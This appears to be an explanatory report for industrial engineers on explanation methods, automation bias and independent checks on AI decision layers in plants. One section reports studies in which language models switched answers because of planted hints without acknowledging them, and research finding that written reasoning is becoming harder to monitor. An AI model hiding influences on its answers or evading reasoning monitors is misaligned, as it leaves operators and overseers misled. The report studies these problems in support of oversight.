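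If LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations in the two-sensor example, it also produces 0.5 and 0.5 for all three rules. Its sum fits the additive rule exactly but is off by 0.25 at every combination for the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful explanation of this simple form may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. A buyer could require this in the specification. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated that random sampling also adds some uncertainty, so an engineer should request the same explanation several times and see whether the bars change.

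A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defined the ideal one as changing the input values as little as possible. When the bearing is hot and vibrating, a monitor using the "either is enough" rule would have shown "run" only if both readings had been normal. Under the other two rules, with a threshold of 0.8, one normal reading would have changed the output to "run". Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the "either is enough" rule from the other two, which the bars could not do. They don't distinguish those two from each other, but at that threshold both models always show the same word.

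However, the display has to list all the smallest changes that would alter the output. The statement "It would show 'run' if the bearing were cool" is true of the first model but leaves out the vibration, which matters just as much. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a method for finding all the closest inputs that change the output and joining them with "or".

The smallest input change that alters the output may also be unrealistic. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) warns that the change can be too slight for a person to notice, and describes limiting counterfactuals to cases in the training data. Even a realistic counterfactual only describes what would change the model's output, which may not reflect the machine's condition. For example, putting a wet cloth on the temperature probe might change "shut down" to "run" while the bearing keeps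 failing.

Other displays show a similar past case. *DisCERN* (2021) retrieves the nearest recorded case with the opposite outcome and looks for the fewest differences that would flip the result. For the compressor, that might be a morning in March with the same vibration but a cooler bearing, when the monitor showed "run". Because the case is real, the engineer can check the maintenance record to see whether "run" was right. But the retrieval software selected the case by its own measure of similarity, and the model may never have compared the two. DisCERN also relies on attribution methods to decide which differences matter, so it can inherit their errors.

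### An explanation system for a grinding plant

Few explanation systems are designed for plant staff. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk et al., 2026) describes one for high-pressure grinding rolls, which crush ore between two rotating cylinders. An optimiser recommends a pressure and a roll speed that bring throughput and particle size as close as possible to their targets. It uses a physics-based model with some parameters fitted to data. The explanation system has to show operators why today's recommendation differs from an earlier one.

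Darm and colleagues start from the fact that, at the best settings, a tiny change in pressure or speed no longer reduces the error. If the incoming ore gets coarser, that stops being true, and the best settings shift. A result from calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives the size of the shift:

∂p\*/∂s = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂p∂s

Here p\* stands for the best settings, s for the inputs and targets, and L for the error that the optimiser minimises. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the settings, and describes how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from p\*. GradientSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, adds up these sensitivities along a path from the old conditions to the new ones to give each input a share of the change. The software then passes the shares and background on the machine to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, which writes the explanation.

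In one scenario, the optimiser lowered the pressure from 125 to 122 bar. The explanation attributed a fall of about 3.5 bar to a coarser product target and a rise of about 0.5 bar to coarser ore. An operator can at least check that these two changes add up to the 3 bar fall on the screen.

The calculation took about 8 seconds, compared with about 6 minutes for a standard SHAP method that treats the optimiser as a black box. In 72 comparisons, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on nearly every input. This is good evidence that the fast method computes SHAP values correctly, but even correct SHAP values have the two-sensor problem. Darm and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 to keep to the numbers, but don't report how often it did.

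The method needs the optimiser's derivatives, so an engineer would probably need the vendor to install it. It also works only when the best settings lie strictly inside the operating limits. For example, it doesn't apply when a limit stops the optimiser from choosing a higher pressure, although an operator might especially want an explanation in that case.

Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines said informally that the explanations were helpful and accurate overall, but they skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation. One reviewer, who had no background in SHAP, could not follow the section explaining the SHAP values. The reviewers also preferred rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8. In response, Darm and colleagues put a one-sentence summary first, rounded the numbers and removed the raw SHAP values.

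These changes probably made the text easier to use, but they also removed the numbers that a reader could check GPT-5's wording against. A site could keep those numbers in a log for its engineer. The team has not yet run a formal user study, and approval from three experts shows that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful.

### How researchers test faithfulness

An explanation can look plausible without reflecting what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image-recognition model. They replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned, and compared the highlights before and after. In a second test, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels. Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation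 and Guided GradCAM, failed because their highlights hardly changed when the weights became random. An edge detector, which has no access to the model, produced very similar pictures.

The 2018 ranking of methods has not held up well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on redesigned tasks. But the basic test is still useful to a buyer. The compressor's engineer can ask the vendor to run the explanation display on a copy of the monitor with scrambled weights. If the bars barely change, they cannot reflect what the trained model learned. Passing is weaker evidence, because SHAP's bars would normally change but could still fail to identify the rule.

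The engineer can run a more direct test herself by changing an input and replaying the recording. If the display gives the bearing temperature the longest bar, replacing the hot reading with a normal one should lower the score more than replacing any other reading. In the two-sensor example, replacing the hot reading lowers the score by 1 under the "both needed" rule, by 0.5 under the additive rule, and not at all under the "either is enough" rule, so one replay distinguishes three models that SHAP's bars could not. With real sensors, she should repeat the test on many recordings and avoid combinations of readings that the machine could never produce.

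Developers do not always test the explanations as carefully as the detector. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes how University of Bristol researchers added four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, to software that detects attacks on a water-treatment testbed. The detectors found all but one of 41 anomalies. The article does not report how often the explanations identified the component under attack, which an operator would need to know. A testbed is a good place to measure this because the people who stage the attacks know which component they targeted.

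### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model that makes the judgement itself can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than bars added afterwards are, because the model uses what it has already written as input for the next words. But other information can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

Researchers test for this by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours another answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind found that the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per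 cent.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that offered an answer obtained without authorisation, but only 35.5 per cent of hints that they had given the same answer before. These percentages also depend on the method, as a second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's study, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

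A plant assistant that reads the shift log could find a similar hint there. If a supervisor has written "probably a bad probe", the assistant might lean towards "run" and then justify that answer using only the temperature trend. The operator would take this justification as independent support for the supervisor's guess.

Which text reaches the operator also matters. By a rougher keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged hints about 87.5 per cent of the time in their reasoning text but only about 28.6 per cent of the time in their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Many products don't show the reasoning text. According to a survey of vendors' documentation in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries instead, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. An engineer choosing an assistant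 should ask whether operators will see the full reasoning, a summary or only the answer, and whether the site can store the full reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, because any short account leaves things out and the reasoning it does include may still have contributed to the answer. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of these cases, so in those cases the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. When models answered 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt would mention a hint from a professor rose to nearly 90 per cent in one model, but more attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting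 or data tags.

This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but an operator still needs to know about the missing influence. If the supervisor's note changed the assistant's answer, an explanation that omits it is misleading, even if every sentence about the temperature is accurate. Sixteen attempts also help little if the operator sees only one.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what advanced models are doing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, and later stages of training can increase the second. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become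 harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though they call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of advanced models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Neither study concerns the small model in a compressor monitor, which writes no reasoning. Both matter to a plant that plans to have a language model advise its operators and to treat its written reasoning as a safeguard, because a later version of the same product may write less informative reasoning.

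### Using an explanation to decide where to look

An explanation can be useful without being faithful if it directs someone to evidence they can check. When the monitor shows "shut down" with a long bar for bearing temperature, a technician can point a handheld infrared thermometer at the bearing housing. If the housing is cool, the probe may be faulty. If it is hot, the operator has a reason independent of the model to stop the machine. Neither the technician nor the operator needs to know which of the three rules produced the bar.

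In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) gave 14 control-room operators at a copper-processing site and a pulp mill a forecasting model with a display of each sensor's importance. Most did not understand the display at first glance, and those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor caused the predicted change. Even so, the display led operators to look at the high-importance sensors first. Testing whether such guidance helps people catch wrong outputs requires experiments with known errors.

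Explanations can also help an engineer find a fault in the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure had not: the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. An industrial model could take a similar shortcut. The copper site's model used the day of the month as an input, which puzzled the operators. An engineer who saw a long bar for the date could change it and replay the recording to check whether the model had learned the maintenance calendar instead of the condition of the machine.

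This use of explanations works best for alarms, because an alarm gives the software something to explain. If the compressor monitor follows the "both needed" rule and only the bearing is hot, the score is 0 and SHAP gives both sensors a bar of zero. The operator sees "run" and nothing to investigate, even if a hot bearing alone is dangerous. A site can reduce this risk by also showing every reading outside its normal range, even if it didn't affect the score.

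## Do people catch wrong outputs, with or without explanations?

An explanation can direct an operator to useful evidence, but the operator still has to notice that the monitor is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence justifies. It can lead an operator to stop a healthy compressor because the screen shows "shut down", even though every gauge reads normal. Psychologists call this an error of commission. It can also cause an error of omission, such as ignoring a rough-sounding bearing because the screen shows "run". Overreliance is a broader term that also covers accepting wrong outputs because of a lack of time or of anything to compare them with.

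### Accuracy and recovery

Suppose the monitor produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. An operator who accepts everything is right 980 times but catches no errors. A second operator, who catches 10 errors but rejects 15 correct outputs, is right 975 times. The first operator is more accurate, but only the second protects the compressor from any of the monitor's mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure *recovery*, the share of wrong outputs that a person replaces with the right answer.

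Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people catch wrong AI answers with and without explanations. They gave 100 science and engineering students ten puzzles, and in each one the student had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. One of these groups saw only the answer. Each of the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the answer, or the AI's probability for each option.

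Students working alone solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the groups with AI help solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The AI-assisted groups differed much more in how often they recovered from the AI's wrong answers. Students who read written explanations recovered from 16.2 per cent of them, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw probabilities. Overall accuracy in these two groups still differed by only about 3.5 percentage points, because the students with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers.

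The difference in recovery is uncertain because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055) and the two groups saw answers from different models, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot. The puzzles were also hard. A student who distrusted a wrong answer still had to find the right one among eight options, whereas an operator who rejects "run" has only one alternative.

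On a verbal task, written explanations did best. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with six right and four wrong AI answers.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
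| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI alone would have scored 60 per cent, so only the group with AI-written explanations did better than the AI. Even those students left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Probabilities were less useful here, perhaps because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A plant that displays the monitor's score could have the same problem when the model scores a hazard at 0.02.

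Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered a visual puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. A plant that surveys its operators about a new explanation display might record a similar rise in confidence as a success.

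### When an explanation persuades

An experiment on drone security came closer to an operator's work. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with some knowledge of AI reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drones. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could use a dashboard with SHAP shares, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs, and the third could ask a language model about the same information.

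The researchers recorded each person's judgement before and after using the interface, so they could identify cases where the participant was right at first and the software was wrong. In these cases, participants who saw only the verdict kept their correct judgement 57 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chat.

Overall accuracy nevertheless rose, from 62 per cent with the verdict alone to 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with the chat. But a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, the software's own accuracy. The explanations raised accuracy mostly by making people more likely to agree with the software, including when it was wrong. Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a fluent answer in plain language makes people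 less inclined to check the data behind it.

Experienced evaluators can be persuaded in a similar way. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new products and services. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Recommendations alone improved the decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which quotes the team's 2026 paper.

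The consultancy Okoone, in a summary of the 2026 paper, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time whether or not they saw a rationale. But the rationales made them more willing to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts wanted to keep. The panel's opinion is a weak standard, because nobody knew which proposals would have succeeded.

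On a compressor, the same tendency might do less harm when the output is "shut down" than when it is "run". A persuasive but wrong reason to stop the machine loses production, while one to keep it running, such as "the vibration is typical of a cold start", could keep an operator from going out to check the bearing.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that fits these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. On this view, showing how the model reached its answer is not enough, and whether that account is faithful matters little for a single decision.

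Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person can check the claim only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort. Similarly, many hard mathematical problems take very long to solve, but their solutions are quick to check.

A highlighted sensor reading rarely lets an operator verify the output. It can look like a good reason when the output is wrong. For example, a broken thermometer may report a hot bearing, which seems a sensible reason to stop a machine that doesn't need to stop. The reading can also look like a bad reason when the output is right, so an operator who notices a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch.

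Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed this gain, but in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

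*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly with 731 online participants. They had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the puzzle alone was a lot of work, but not in small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same route but did not help, because people had to trace them onto the maze. When the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead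 of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. People check when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, or when being right matters enough to justify the effort. This may also explain why written explanations did poorly on Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles and well on their verbal ones. A reader can test a verbal argument against the question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Effort does not explain why the AI's explanations worked better than the experts', so the wording must matter too.

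In the maze experiments, every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, a crossed wall. Plant operators can't count on one. The bar chart on the compressor monitor has no equivalent, so if the model misses a failing bearing, the bars may look exactly as they do when the compressor is healthy.

Fok and Weld also point out that a valid route proves the maze has an exit, but an invalid route doesn't prove it has none. Checks on the compressor are similarly one-sided. A dangerously hot bearing gives a technician good grounds to reject "run", but a cool one rules out only that hazard.

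### Evidence and expert disagreement

Evidence may help people verify an answer more than an account of the model's reasoning does. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use each verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, or of why the AI was more or less certain.

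Participants used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. They named the documents as a basis for 68 per cent of their decisions, more often than any other source. But explanations seemed to make participants less inclined to check the documents. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups that had one.

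The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch. Participants could also reject a verdict without penalty by asking for more research, but an operator who does this with a gas compressor may have to stop the machine first.

Evidence helps less when experts disagree about what it means. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and movement. An AI suggested where the awakenings were. In some sessions it also showed its confidence and highlighted the signals that most influenced its suggestions.

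When the professionals used the AI to check work they had already done, their scores relative to the AI's own on the same recordings were about 30 per cent higher with explanations than with suggestions alone. However, these scores measured agreement with the annotations used to train the AI. When they were scored against a consensus that included their own unaided work, AI help did not improve their results on average. They found more real awakenings but also accepted more false ones. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, they had agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so they had no shared standard for rejecting them.

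Explanations also took time. When the professionals checked their own work, the median session lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When they had the AI's help from the start, it lasted 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. Some of the extra time was due to the instructions, which required them to engage with the explanations. All eight said that explanations helped them validate the suggestions. One said that the work went much faster, but that person had been faster with explanations in one setting and had taken about twice as long in the other.

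A judgment about a compressor is easier to check than one about sleep in one respect, because someone can eventually open the bearing and see whether the judgment was right. But the operator has to decide before then, and two experienced operators may hear the same machine and disagree.

### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a group of techniques that make people think before they can accept an answer. For example, the operator might look at the vibration trend and the bearing temperature, write "run" or "shut down" in the log, and only then see the monitor's output. If the two differed, the operator would know to look again.

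In the sleep study, participants who marked a recording alone before reviewing the AI's suggestions came closer to the correct number of awakenings than participants who had suggestions from the start. Their tendency to undercount fell by about 24 percentage points. But these sessions took about twice as long, and six of the eight professionals preferred to have the AI's help from the beginning. The study tested few people and used a different recording for each kind of session, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

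Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing led participants to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so operators will probably complain about such a procedure even when it works.

People don't always stand by a judgement they have written down. The drone participants also made a first judgement, and those using the chat gave up most of their correct judgements when the software disagreed. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, students whose first answer conflicted with the AI's switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 per cent when it was highest. Such confidence protects people from bad advice only if they tend to be confident when they are right.

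The time this procedure takes in a plant depends on how often the layer produces a verdict. If the compressor monitor produces one every hour and each independent judgement takes ten minutes, the crew would spend four hours a day on one machine. A site could instead ask for one judgement per shift, at a time the operator doesn't choose. The procedure also suits scheduled verdicts better than alarms. When a "shut down" alarm appears, the operator has already seen the output, and hiding it to allow time for thought would be dangerous.

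### From volunteers to trained operators

Most of these experiments involved students or online volunteers, and the field has the same limitation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people separate right from wrong AI advice, and found that 20 used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise. Attempts to improve reliance produced seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no clear effect.

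Trained operators have advantages over volunteers. They know how the process normally behaves and can consult other instruments and colleagues, and their mistakes could injure a coworker. The maze experiments suggest that people check more when the stakes are higher, even if the stake is only 50 cents.

Other differences make operators less likely to catch errors. The AI was wrong in 20 per cent of the mazes, 30 per cent of the drone alerts, 40 per cent of the puzzles and half of the factual claims. Researchers need frequent errors to measure recovery in an hour. A good industrial monitor might be wrong once in several hundred outputs, and an operator who has seen it be right for months has less reason to check the next one. Recovery rates could therefore be lower in a control room than in the laboratory.

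Fok and Weld's discussion of appropriate reliance suggests that it is hard to get operators to catch wrong outputs just by telling them to be more sceptical. Reliance is usually defined as appropriate if the output turns out to be right. Fok and Weld prefer to call it appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. By that standard, an operator whose own judgement is right 95 per cent of the time should usually defer to a monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Deferring is sensible on average, but it does not protect against the rare miss unless the operator has evidence about that particular case.

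Few of the recent experiments test misses, in which the software gives no warning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested them by having students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so the aid had changed how closely people watched them.

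Professionals can fall into the same habit. In a session with bare suggestions, one of the sleep scorers looked only at the places the AI had marked, and so would have missed any awakening that the AI missed. The trained operators at Three Mile Island also discounted a hot drain pipe that contradicted the indicator light.

Surveys of professionals can't show how often they would catch an error. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed an AI assistant for avoiding collisions to 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or watch officers. Respondents tended to say the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. But all its advice was correct, so the survey didn't test whether they would reject a wrong manoeuvre. Several respondents worried that officers would stop thinking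 for themselves and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The seafarers' worry is an old one in process control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that designers do not know how to automate. Operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

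Monitoring automation and taking over from it both become harder as the automation improves. People can't watch a display closely for much longer than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. To take over, operators need practice, which they no longer get, and an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator takes over late and in unusual conditions.

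Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies to AI decision layers. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. She called this an impossible task. That conclusion is too strong when the operator has evidence the computer lacks, such as the sound of the machine, but it is hard to avoid when the operator sees only the same readings as the model and is less able to interpret them.

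Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. ENEOS's distillation tower is a present-day example. AI now makes the valve adjustments that operators used to make nearly 100 times a day, so a recently hired operator may have little experience making them by hand.

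Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they rarely practised doing so. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Operators need this kind of thinking to catch a wrong output from a decision layer.

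*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill after using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. It compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

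The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other explanations are possible. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations done with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. Such software normally increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill, although they could have become less attentive.

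The study is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. No comparable before-and-after figures exist for the ENEOS tower, but the plant could collect some by having operators run it by hand at intervals and recording how well they hold the level. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control of this kind, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Each hour of manual control would lose some of the steam that the AI saves, while simulator practice would not.

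## Which checks work without opening the model?

Operators who can run the plant by hand still need a reason to doubt the AI at a given moment, and they will rarely find one on the AI layer's own screen. It has to come from something the layer does not control. Plants already have several possible sources, such as a technician with a meter or a relay that cuts the power, and none of them requires access to the model's weights.

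### A second instrument

Suppose the compressor sounds rough while the screen shows "run". A technician presses a portable vibration meter against the bearing housing and reads 9 millimetres per second, up from 3 at the same spot on last month's round. The operator now has evidence that does not depend on the monitor's probe, electronics or weights.

Checking the model's output against a second instrument requires that the instrument work, that someone read it, and that there be an earlier reading for comparison. This check catches a dead probe, swapped channels, and any wrong output about a hazard that the second instrument can also register. It misses hazards that neither instrument registers, and a second sensor on the same loose bracket may give wrong readings along with the first. A technician may also need ten minutes to reach the machine, and a bearing in its last stage of failure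 may not last that long.

The crew should decide in advance what to do about a contradictory reading. CISA recommends training staff in what to do when an AI output proves invalid. A written rule might require the crew to stop the compressor whenever the portable meter reads above 7, whatever the screen shows. The rule should specify an action as well as a threshold, because the crew at Three Mile Island had a threshold and still explained the reading away.

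### Checking against physics

Mass and energy that enter a piece of equipment must leave it or build up inside it. Engineers can therefore calculate mass and energy balances from ordinary instrument readings, without knowing anything about the model.

Compressing a gas heats it, and physics gives the least possible heating. If natural gas enters at 20°C and the machine doubles its pressure, a perfect compressor would deliver it at about 71°C:

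T₂ = T₁ × (p₂/p₁)^((k − 1)/k) = 293 × 2^(0.3/1.3) ≈ 344 kelvin

Here T is the absolute temperature, p the pressure, and k a property of the gas, about 1.3 in this case. A real compressor with 80 per cent efficiency heats the gas further, to about 84°C. If the outlet thermometer reads 100°C, the calculated efficiency falls to about 64 per cent. Gas may be leaking back through worn seals, or one of the readings may be wrong. If the thermometer reads 60°C, some instrument must be wrong, because no compressor could produce that temperature without cooling. The monitor may then be basing its "run" output on the same false data.

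This balance would probably miss a failing bearing. If the compressor draws 5 megawatts and the bearing wastes an extra 10 kilowatts as friction, the change is 0.2 per cent, which is smaller than the error of most plant instruments. The engineer can do better by drawing the balance around the bearing alone. Suppose 1 kilogram of lubricating oil passes through it each second and warms by 15°C. At 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the oil carries away 30 kilowatts. If the oil later warms by 20°C, friction has gone up by a third. This smaller balance needs an oil flow meter and two thermometers, which the site may have to buy.

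A balance can show that a reading or output is impossible, but many wrong outputs are physically possible. The method therefore works better for layers that output a quantity, such as the heat recovered in a distillation tower, than for layers that output a single word.

### Fixed limits, and the machine that lost them

A conventional safety system uses its own sensor and simple logic to stop the machine when a measured quantity crosses a set value, without waiting for a person to act on a strange reading. On the compressor, a relay might shut off the motor when a bearing reaches 107°C, whatever the AI's output. Industrial standards cover such systems in detail.

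A fixed limit needs a quantity that reveals the hazard, a value chosen beforehand, and an action that makes the machine safe. It works even when nobody foresaw the cause, because a temperature relay responds to high temperature whatever produced it. But it misses dangerous combinations of readings that are each within their limits. A bearing at 95°C with moderate vibration might be close to failure, and a plant may have bought a learned model to recognise such combinations.

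Better software can make a plant's old limits look redundant. AECL acted on that belief when it designed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which block an action unless a condition holds, and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died.

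Leveson and Turner link the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, to a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The older Therac-20 had the same error, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone.

An independent sensor is useful only if it still reads correctly in the worst case. A vibration probe whose maximum reading is 10 millimetres per second would show 10 for a machine shaking at 30. In the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents, the beam was so intense that it saturated the machine's radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose, so operators had little chance of catching the error. At a clinic in Georgia, a patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible.

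AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors but put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that number through testing would take about 300 billion error-free trials. After the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and demanded a hardware interlock. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong.

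Users had asked for the source code, and AECL had refused. Leveson and Turner report that a clinic in Halifax had meanwhile installed its own radiation detector, which let staff measure the machine's radiation output even though they could not inspect its software.

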